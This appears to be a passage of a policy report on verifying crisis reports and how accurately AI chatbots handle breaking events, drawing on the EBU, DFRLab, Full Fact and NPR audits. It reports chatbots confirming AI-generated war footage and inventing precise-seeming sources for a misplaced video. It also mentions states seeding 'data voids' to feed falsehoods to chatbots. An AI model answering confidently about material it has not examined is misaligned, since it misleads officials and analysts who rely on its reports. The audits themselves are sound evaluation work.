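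Finding where footage or a photograph was taken can be quick. After police arrested a bombing suspect in Linden, New Jersey, in 2016, an investigator could find the street from four digits of a phone number and parts of two words on a shop sign. Bellingcat estimates the whole check should take about five minutes. But one piece of footage connected with the loss of Flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, took 19 months to place, according to First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*. Ukraine's defence ministry had said the footage came from near an airfield in Kramatorsk, but searchers found no match within 10 kilometres of it. Linden had legible signs and street-level photographs online, which might not be available for a dark harbour at two in the morning.

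Finding the exact location of an event may not verify the most important claim about it. In March 2022 Russia's defence ministry published a video of a drone strike, supposedly on Ukraine's Aidar battalion. Jarvis and Taylor, in *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans*, traced the video to the village of Starohnativka, but the building's location does not show whether members of the battalion were inside.

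Shadows can show the time of day. One photograph from the day of the MH17 attack showed a Buk missile launcher in the town of Torez. Higgins worked out where the photographer had stood and which way the shadows pointed, then used a website that calculates the sun's position to estimate the time as about 12:30 p.m. Local residents later supported this estimate. Around midday in July at that latitude, the sun's compass direction changes by about 30 degrees an hour, so misreading a shadow by 5 degrees would shift the estimate by only ten minutes.

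The date is harder to determine, because the sun follows almost the same path in late May as in mid-July. The European Broadcasting Union's guide *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* recommends using weather records, plants and half-finished buildings to narrow it down. In the Linden case, the sky was overcast and the ground damp in both the photographs and the video.

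Finally, investigators compare the item with data from a sensor that the person who posted it doesn't control, such as a satellite, a seismometer or another camera. This check overturned a widely accepted reading of a 2023 video from Gaza, described below.

### Grading what remains uncertain

Verification often ends without a clear yes or no, so intelligence services grade reports. NATO's system, known as the Admiralty code, grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The wording below comes from *Admiralty Scale*, a version that software can attach to a report as a tag.

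| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

According to *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, in the newsletter pangearesearch, a report graded B2 comes from a source with a good record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The dockworker is a stranger, so he would start at F. His report might get a 3, improving to a 2 once other people nearby mentioned the bangs.

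Grading the source separately from the report helps when a reliable source carries a false report. The hacked Associated Press tweet of 2013 came from an account that deserved an A or B, but an editor who noticed that no other outlet had the story could still have given the tweet itself a 4.

The last grades on the two scales, F for reliability and 6 for credibility, mean that the analyst doesn't know. Software that converted the letters into scores from one to six would wrongly rank an unknown witness below a proven liar. Circular reporting, which OHCHR warns about, can also give a report an undeserved 1, the highest credibility grade.

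A single number also works poorly for a report that is only partly true, like the first reports of the missile in Poland in 2022. An analyst could grade each claim separately, giving "explosions at the port" a 2 and "an attack on the port" a 6. The US military's standard for map symbols, *MIL-STD-2525B w/CHANGE 2*, has a field for the letter and number, so a commander's screen can show the grade with the icon.

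### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people in the grounds of Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Local reports appeared within about 20 minutes. The Hamas-run health ministry blamed Israel, and The New York Times soon led its website with "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says", according to Poynter (2023). The figure of 500 apparently came from mistranslating a statement that counted both the dead and the injured.

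An aide to Israel's prime minister then posted that the Israeli air force had struck a Hamas base inside a hospital. He deleted the post after Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. For a short time, software comparing the two sides' claims would have found them agreeing that Israel was responsible. Analysts normally give weight to a claim that embarrasses the side making it, but the aide may only have been reacting to the news.

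The newspaper later removed the word "strike" from its headline, according to Lawfare. Six days after the explosion, its editors published a note, quoted by Nieman Lab (2023), conceding that the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas". They also wrote that within two hours the top of the website had reflected the dispute over responsibility. The first headline had named its source, but an aggregator's summary could easily have dropped the attribution.

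Political leaders reacted within hours, without waiting for an investigation. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, withdrew from a summit with President Biden and the leaders of Jordan and Egypt, and Jordan cancelled it. People protested in more than a dozen countries, and a crowd in Jordan tried to storm the Israeli embassy. Much of this anger was about a real event, an explosion that killed people sheltering at a hospital during a heavy bombardment. Some of it would probably have followed even if the first reports had given the cause as unknown.

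Outside analyses began the next day, when Channel 4 News questioned Israel's account of where the rocket came from. On 20 October the London research group Forensic Architecture concluded that the munition had come from the direction of Israel. A day later the Associated Press, CNN and The Wall Street Journal each concluded that a misfired Palestinian rocket was the likely cause. All three relied partly on an Al Jazeera broadcast that showed a light rising over Gaza and breaking apart shortly before the explosion.

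That reading of the video was wrong. After comparing the broadcast with footage from other cameras, The New York Times reported on 24 October that the light was a missile launched from Israel, which had exploded at least 3.2 kilometres from the hospital (Middle East Eye's *Israel-Palestine war*). The missile broke up about seven seconds before the hospital explosion, so its debris would have had to travel faster than sound, averaging more than 450 metres a second, to cause it. The Associated Press and CNN corrected their articles in November, although the Associated Press still thought a misfired rocket was the most likely cause. Three newsrooms had seemed to confirm one another because they had all made the same mistake about the same clip.

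Human Rights Watch (2023) published its findings 40 days after the explosion. In a video filmed 160 metres from the hospital, its researchers heard a munition with a motor, which ruled out an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb. The crater was about 90 centimetres long and 60 wide, too small for a large air-dropped bomb. The fire damage fitted burning rocket fuel. The researchers judged a large Israeli bomb "highly unlikely" and found the evidence consistent with a rocket of the kind Palestinian groups use, but they couldn't say who had launched it.

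The timing was consistent with such a rocket but didn't prove there was one. A Palestinian group had fired a barrage from about five kilometres away, 43 seconds before the explosion. A rocket flying straight to the hospital would have needed an average speed of only about 116 metres a second. But Human Rights Watch could follow the rockets only for the first seconds of flight, and couldn't confirm that any of them passed over the hospital.

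Fragments of the munition might settle the question. A witness said that staff of Gaza's interior ministry had collected them all, and a Hamas official promised to show them to the world. Another official then said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Human Rights Watch noted that substantial parts of a munition usually survive.

Forensic Architecture continued to dispute the rocket theory, arguing in February 2024 that all 17 rockets in the barrage had burned up their fuel in flight and so could not have caused the fire. The death toll is also uncertain. Gaza's health ministry counted 471 dead, while US intelligence estimated the number at the low end of 100 to 300 (NDTV's *Human Rights Body Says Rocket Misfire Likely Cause Of Gaza Hospital Blast*). There is strong evidence against a large Israeli bomb but less complete evidence for a Palestinian rocket, and nobody has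 publicly identified the munition.

The accusation against Israel spread within minutes and the summit collapsed within hours, but the first outside analyses took about a day, and correcting their main mistake took a week. Even an excellent analyst could not have shortened that delay much, because there were no clear daylight pictures of the damage until the next morning. At 7:30 p.m. she could have accurately reported an explosion at the hospital with many casualties and an unknown cause, and her government would still have known from that report that it faced a crisis.

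### Who does the checking

Anyone can call themselves an open-source investigator. Higgins taught himself, and tells beginners that they will learn quickly "by just doing it". This openness has produced some very good work, including the reconstruction of the Buk launcher's route, but a watch officer has no licence or exam result to judge an unfamiliar account by.

The quality of these accounts is hard to measure. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (Niu, Stillman and Kruspe, 2025) rated around 9% of their tweets untrustworthy and gave a further 26% middling scores, but it had no list of true and false claims about the war in Ukraine to check them against. Instead, it averaged the scores of two ready-made AI models, one of them built to detect misinformation about COVID-19. The 9% is therefore better understood as the share of tweets that these models scored as resembling misinformation, and they might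 have missed a careful fake written in dry military language.

The sample in *A dataset of Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) Tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war* (Niu, Seeberger and colleagues, 2024) was also broad. It started with users who posted open-source findings and grew to 1,040 accounts by adding others connected to them. Some of these people were probably commentators who had never verified anything.

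The findings about groups are more useful. The 2025 study used retweets and mentions to sort accounts into clusters, and the larger clusters differed in which side they favoured and how much apparent misinformation they spread. The clusters differed less clearly in misinformation under a second, more elaborate method. Almost 82% of the tweets took neither side, so a reader may not recognise a partisan account from its tone. If ten accounts in one cluster agree about a missile strike, their agreement may be circular reporting. Agreement between accounts that normally oppose each other is better evidence, although the aide's post about Al-Ahli shows that such agreement can mislead too.

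### Pictures that are missing or invented

Investigators depend on satellite companies for many of their images, and governments can limit what those companies sell. From the late 1990s the United States barred American firms from selling images of Israel and the Palestinian territories sharper than about two metres per pixel. In 2020 it relaxed the limit to 40 centimetres. The Al-Ahli crater would have been smaller than one pixel under the old rule and about two pixels long under the new one. Cloud, darkness and the satellite's orbit also limit when it can take useful images.

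Synthetic images can appear to show events that never happened. In 2017 Bellingcat could reasonably tell readers that altering a video took much more skill than altering a photograph, and that fakers mostly reused old footage. By the 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran, AI had made convincing new footage easy to produce. A generated video has no earlier copy, so a reverse image search finds nothing, a result that used to be a mild sign that footage was authentic. Satellite images are no longer a safe reference either. The cover of the Berkeley Protocol shows a fake satellite image made with AI in 2020.

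Checks that compare several sources should be harder to fool than checks of a single video. Someone who fakes a video of a burning port has to get the buildings, shadows and weather right. If investigators compare it with other footage, the faker also needs matching videos from other angles, and can't stop residents from filming the undamaged port. But residents' footage may take an hour to appear, and in a closed military area there may be nobody able to film.

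### What software can do, and what it has to wait for

| Step | Can software do it in principle? | What may not exist when the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Save the item | Yes, in seconds | The original, if someone has deleted it |
| Find the first upload | Yes, on public platforms | A public copy of a private message |
| Search for earlier copies | Mostly | Any earlier copy, if the fake is new |
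| Match landmarks | Often | A clear view of the place |
| Fix the time | Yes, if the place and shadows are clear | Daylight |
| Compare with other sensors | Yes, where it has access to the data | The next satellite image or a second video |
| Establish who did it | Only in part | Fragments, witnesses or a reliable admission |

The next section covers measurements of how well current AI systems perform such checks. But even perfect software would have to wait for some of the evidence. In the case of the dockworker, it could save his post, find the earliest public copy and compare any video with a map of the harbour, all within the 15 minutes that the Marines have to report. But the evidence that would distinguish an accident from an attack might not exist until firefighters had put out the flames and somebody had looked inside the fuel tank.

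## Measured accuracy of AI systems on breaking events

Software was turning news stories into records of events well before ChatGPT, and political scientists had begun to check those records. In Science, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) tested two such databases: GDELT, the source of the inflated map of Nigerian kidnappings, and ICEWS, a crisis early-warning system that the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained. They asked whether different systems report the same events and whether those events happened. The results are dated because neither database used a modern language model, but both questions apply to any aggregator.

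### Databases of news events

Wang and colleagues compared daily counts of protests in Latin America from two databases, GDELT and ICEWS, with a hand-coded dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that two counts rose and fell together, and 0 would mean that one count did not help predict the other. The average correlation with the hand-coded data was 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS. Squared, these correlations mean that each database accounted for only about 5% of the daily variation in the hand-coded counts. The two databases also agreed little with each other, with a correlation of 0.32.

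To measure how many GDELT protest records described actual protests, the team took 344,481 that still had a working link to a news story. Software removed duplicates and stories about old or irrelevant events, leaving 113,932 records, and a classifier judged that 49.5% of these described actual protests. People who coded 1,000 records by hand reached a similar figure. Before any cleaning, only 21% of the links led to a story about an actual protest. The figure for ICEWS was about 80%, but its records had already passed a keyword filter, so the fair comparison is with GDELT's 49.5%.

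Both databases did better with large waves of protest, with weekly or monthly totals, and with countries that the Western press covers closely. A government could have used either one to notice the surge of protest in Venezuela in early 2014, but could not have relied on them to learn whether a particular protest happened on a given day. A watch officer monitoring a port needs information much closer to the second kind.

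Language models should avoid some of these mistakes. GDELT matched words against a dictionary one sentence at a time, so it often mistook a story about an old event for news of a new one. A model that reads the whole article has a better chance of noticing that the event is old. But designers of newer systems have not always tested whether the events were real. Belcastro and colleagues, whose system writes disaster reports for police and firefighters, used about 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters, which people had labelled by subject, such as damage or missing persons, and not by whether they were true. The team also excluded tweets labelled "don't know can't judge" as outliers. That makes sense for disaster relief, where the disaster itself is not in doubt, but in a military crisis the posts that nobody can judge matter most.

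### Chatbots and the news

One of the largest tests of AI on current affairs took place between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers. As EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, which ran the study with the BBC.)

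That headline figure covers several faults that matter differently in a crisis. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers. It included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Serious errors of fact or quotation affected 20%. Gemini had by far the worst overall result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. But it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors, which the EBU counted in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Gemini would therefore have given an official slightly more reliable facts, but its answers would have been much harder for an analyst to check.

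The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Between the two studies, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results.

Questions about fast-moving stories produced some of the worst answers. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck about two months earlier. The EBU acknowledges that it asked about few developing stories because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions in advance. The error rate on the day of an event is therefore probably higher than the study found.

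At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default before the results came out, and both companies have released stronger models since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent test from mid-July 2026. Reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked six chatbots about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if the story were true. The chatbots corrected the falsehood in about three-quarters of the 180 answers. For example, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected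 the premise.

This is a good result. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed most often. But 15 stories is a small sample, since each one accounts for 12 of the 180 answers. All the questions were in English. NPR named the products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) but not the model versions.

In one of the answers NPR counted as failures, Meta AI attributed a fake story to the French magazine Le Point. The story came from a video in the magazine's style, which claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. In its sixth paragraph, the answer said that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, so a reader who got that far would have learned that the claim was doubtful. An automated one-line summary would probably have kept the magazine's name and left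 out the doubt.

Accuracy also varies with language. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, because they drew on different sources in each language. An aggregator that reads 150 languages may therefore be less reliable in some of them than its average suggests. This could matter in a crisis over Taiwan, when many of the first posts would be in Mandarin.

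### Pictures from the wars with Iran

The EBU tested chatbots on news that professional reporters had already covered, but during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, users of X asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, about pictures that nobody had checked. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers 12 to 15 June, when Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

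The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined Grok's responses to an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and received 312 replies. At first, Grok confirmed the damage in Tel Aviv in 31% of the replies, and in another 3% it accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Some replies cited text in the video reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic. Grok sometimes confirmed the strike and denied it within the same minute.

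Such inconsistency can do harm when several people check the same story. If each answer has a 31% chance of being wrong and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of three officers receives a false confirmation is:

1 − 0.69³ ≈ 67%

The officer who gets the alarming answer is also the one most likely to pass it on. Random errors are easy to correct, since anyone who asked about this video 20 times and took the majority answer would usually have been right. But asking again doesn't help when the model is wrong for a consistent reason, such as a false story that it finds every time it searches.

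In a second case, Grok called an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported Iranian strikes on Israel, which made the video seem plausible. However, DFRLab examined more than 170 Grok replies about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. This difference would be expected if Grok assesses claims by how well they fit the news, because strikes on Tel Aviv were happening and the Qaani story was bizarre.

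Newer models available by the 2026 war still made this kind of mistake. In February, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) began asking several chatbots a neutral question just before it published each of its articles, and again afterwards. It used GPT-5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, some of which several models shared. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate cannot be calculated.

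The list still shows which mistakes the models tended to make. In 14 of the 33 errors from before publication, a model labeled fake or edited pictures and videos as real. In two more, ChatGPT misidentified scenes from a video game and an Egyptian television series as real war footage. In another ten, a model assigned genuine material to the wrong place, date or event. These tasks roughly match what investigators call synthetic-image detection and geolocation, though a proper test of either would use a large set of images with known origins and measure how far off each answer was.

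One of the videos showed a blaze beside Glasgow's Central Station, in Scotland. Grok said that it showed Tel Aviv after Iranian missiles had hit the city. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, but as a fire on Corkidi Street, in footage that it said the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024. The date, outlet and street make ChatGPT's answer look like the work of someone who has traced the video, as Bellingcat's volunteers do, and a busy analyst might well accept it.

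OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached its model through a developer channel and had given it links to social media posts instead of the image files. If ChatGPT could not open the pictures, its answers are little evidence of how well it can read them. They would still show that it sometimes answers confidently about pictures it hasn't seen, and an aggregator that passes links to a model would have the same problem. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. By then Full Fact had published its articles, so the retest was much easier than the original test.

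Only one of the 33 errors was a rejection of genuine material, when Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Full Fact asked about claims it was preparing to debunk, so nearly all the right answers were some version of "no", and a program that called everything false would have scored very well. The result therefore doesn't show that models seldom reject true reports.

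ASL19, a group that works on Iran, found both good and bad answers from Grok. In March, its *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) described replies that gave the wrong time or place for footage, confused real pictures with AI-generated ones and changed with the language of the question. A later review, *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), counted how often Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok cited it three times on 27 February, the day before the war began, 147 times on the 28th and 214 times on 1 March. Many of these citations concerned the strike on the school in Minab. Some posts claimed that videos of the strike came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok could answer because Factnameh had traced key footage to the school. These counts do not show what share of Grok's answers were right.

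### Forecasting contests

Chatbots do much better at reading many reports and judging how likely something is. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

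100 × ln(b / h)

Here b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the humans gave it. An average of −0.26 is very close to a tie. If the humans had given an event 60%, the bots would typically have given it 59.8%. About a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average was −20, which corresponds to 49% against the humans' 60%.

In the spring 2026 round, which Metaculus describes in detail, the bots had an hour and a half for each question, while the professionals had three days and could discuss it with one another, which makes the result more impressive. Nine of the ten best-placed outside teams that answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, and labs have released stronger models since. Both sides worked mainly from public information. This is good evidence that current AI systems can weigh public reports about as well as experts,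 and faster.

It is less clear that the skill carries over to a fresh alert. A typical spring question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Someone had written each question carefully, with background and exact rules for settling it, and the answer usually depended on trends that newspapers had covered for months. An aggregator must first identify the question from a few posts about bangs. Forecasters also predict what will happen, whereas a watch officer needs to know whether something has already happened.

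Good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, and Metaculus instructed its own bots to do the same. This habit would be valuable on a watch floor, since a program that started from the rarity of missile attacks would be hard to fool with three posts. It would also be slow to recognize a real surprise attack, and an average score can conceal that weakness. Suppose the humans give a surprise attack 10%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots' score on that question is 100 × ln(0.1), or about −230. Spread over the 99 questions that both teams answered in the spring, that miss would lower the bots' average by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap in either 2026 round. If the questions include no surprise attack, the score won't reflect the weakness at all.

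Forecasters disagree about how much the bots have improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion to Wilson's on a different set of questions. But the institute last collected predictions from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests, in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the best humans resist overreacting to striking news, while an AI that follows market prices "will move when the market moves". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, which had disappeared by 2026. Its point about markets still matters if people place deliberately misleading bets on Polymarket.

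### The first hour of a crisis

An average can be high even if a system does badly at the moment that matters most. Suppose 10% of the questions put to a chatbot concern events less than an hour old and it gets 60% of those right, while it gets 95% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 91.5%

A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy of 91.5% would not know that the system was wrong on four in ten of the newest events. These numbers are invented, but differences between the published tests suggest that the problem is real.

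| Test | AI systems | What the AI could find online | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity | News coverage, usually weeks old or more | Serious errors of fact or quotation in 20% of answers |
| DFRLab, June 2025 | Grok | No correction yet on X | 31% of replies confirmed a fake |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | GPT-5, Grok 4, three Gemini models | Full Fact's article had not yet appeared | 33 errors, out of an unknown total |
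| NPR, July 2026 | Six chatbots | NewsGuard had already checked every claim | About a quarter of answers failed |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions and scoring differ. Researchers got a cleaner comparison by observing the same system before and after a correction. A community note, a correction written by X's users, appeared under the airport video by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok began citing it at 2:40 and used it 67 times to identify the video as false. Its accuracy improved, although a few replies still called the video real. In Full Fact's trial, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture from a Ryanair flight answered correctly after the article was published. However, Grok continued to classify a fake photograph of Iranians linking hands around a power plant as real.

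These audits therefore partly measure how quickly people publish fact checks. A chatbot that finds a good fact check within a minute is very useful to a user who asks on the second day, but in the first minutes after the dockworker's post there is none to find. Even Full Fact's earlier round of questions came later than that, after its reporters had finished an article.

The sources available in the first hour may also be false. A "data void" is a subject on which there is little reliable information online, and Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that Russia, China and Iran have used such gaps to feed falsehoods to chatbots. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A sudden explosion in a closed port creates this situation. Somebody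 who knew about the explosion in advance could have a dozen articles ready, and those articles might be the only detailed accounts for a while.

Early in a breaking event, the best answer is often that nobody knows yet, but most of the tests give little credit for it. NPR counted an answer as successful only if it opened with a correct yes or no, or challenged the false premise, and then reached the right conclusion. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss sensitive topics. Declining to answer is a fault in a news service, but an officer who gets no answer about a supposed attack is better off than one who gets a false confirmation. A military buyer can't tell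 which to expect from a failure rate that combines the two.

Stronger models could narrow the gap between accuracy in the first hour of an event and average accuracy. A good model can detect that a claim comes only from new accounts, or that only one video has emerged from a crowded port. In NPR's test, ChatGPT flagged that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. This kind of reasoning doesn't depend on a published fact check, so it would work at any hour. Where the evidence doesn't exist yet, a better model should be judged by how often it indicates that the answer is unknown.

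### The missing false-alert rate

These studies tested public databases, consumer chatbots and forecasting bots, not the systems described at the start, such as Dataminr's alerts, NATO's Maven system or the CIA's Osiris. A commercial alert service may do better than Grok, since its designers built it to detect breaking events and can tune it for each customer, but it may do worse on the rare events that matter most, as the earlier arithmetic about alerts showed. Dataminr's chief executive reported how early its alert about the strikes on Iran was, but not how many of its alerts are wrong.

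Governments need to know the false-alert rate, which is the share of harmless events that set off a warning, and the share of real attacks that the system misses. Neither can be calculated from the audits above. A vendor would have to publish both, because it can lower one by letting the other rise. It would also have to give separate figures for the first hour of an event and for reports of attacks, as opposed to storms and road accidents.

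Measuring the rate of false alerts would take work, but existing methods are enough. If a tester checks n harmless events and the system raises no false alerts, the true false-alert rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under 0.01%, the level at which about half the alerts in the earlier example would be true, a tester would need some 30,000 harmless events without a false alert. A large service might process that many in a day. The difficult part is confirming that the events were harmless, which someone would have to do for at least a sample.

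Missed attacks are harder to measure because real ones are rare. By the same rule, a tester would need about 300 attacks without a miss to show that a system catches 99% of them. The war in Ukraine has included far more than 300, so a government could test a service on missile strikes there. It would learn less about how the service would perform in the opening minutes of a war between two other states, since the service has years of data on which Ukrainian accounts are reliable.

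Outsiders can't run these tests without records from the vendors or their customers. Chatbot companies have been reluctant to share even simpler facts. When NPR (2025) reported on the use of chatbots to check war footage, none had released figures on how often people ask about current events. The Pentagon is better able to run the tests because it receives the alerts and often learns later, from its own sensors and staff, which ones were true.

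## Experiments on how people respond to warnings and machine advice

Officers can trust a machine too much or too little, and both mistakes have cost lives. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames failures in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and units that had grown used to its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer.

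People show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, when they reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. A single bad outcome doesn't prove either one, because an officer who acts on a warning from a system that is right 99% of the time may have behaved sensibly even if that warning was false. Researchers therefore need many trials in which they know the right answer.

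### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right.

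People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners learn enough about AI to be impressed by it before they learn how it fails. Participants who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice, about 18% of the time if they got every practice round right, compared with over 25% if they got none right.

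These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, not how often the AI misled them, because some of the advice was correct. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, much less often than a government would accept from a real system. Nobody told the participants how often it was right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also gone to university and were 25 or younger.

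| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Misled when the AI was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Overall switching is about twice as high in the study's summary table as in the middle rows, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

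The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, but hardly at all to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers 6.5% of the time for an AI and 6.1% for a human. Shanahan wants labels on machine-written assessments. If serving officers behave like the cadets, noting only that AI was involved may do little good. Including how often the system had been right on similar events might help more.

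It is less clear that West Point's training made the difference. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove its cause. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Those who did were mostly in their early twenties and had never run a watch floor.

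Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive doubt much more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. They describe it as covering only rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet rounds they count are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been correct in about half of those, or 258, and they count 229 as rejections. Cadets were usually right to begin with, so in many of the 229 they had probably just kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

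The experiment could not test how people respond when the machine fails to raise an alarm, because participants could not change their answers in the rounds without advice. A watch officer who relies on an aggregator faces this danger whenever there is no alarm, since an attack the software misses gives the officer no warning to question.

A more accurate system may also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an aggregator gets 10% of its reports wrong and officers catch half the errors, so 5% of all reports are wrong and get through. A better version gets 2% wrong, but officers now catch only one error in ten, so 1.8% of all reports are wrong and get through. The better system is still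 safer overall, but a false report planted in it has a 90% chance of getting past the officers, up from 50%.

### Eight minutes as president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt used a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit to try to reproduce the fear of an attack more closely than pictures of aircraft can. The participant plays the president of the United States, learns that nuclear missiles are on the way and has a few minutes to decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Between September and December 2021, they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

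In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to an interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of the participants in a simulated nuclear crisis launched, often escalating the conflict, even when they had been warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Weiner attributes this to people in a crisis falling back on learned language and habits, which leads them to protect military assets before human lives. A real president would have less need to hurry than the simulation suggests, because there would be submarines in reserve.

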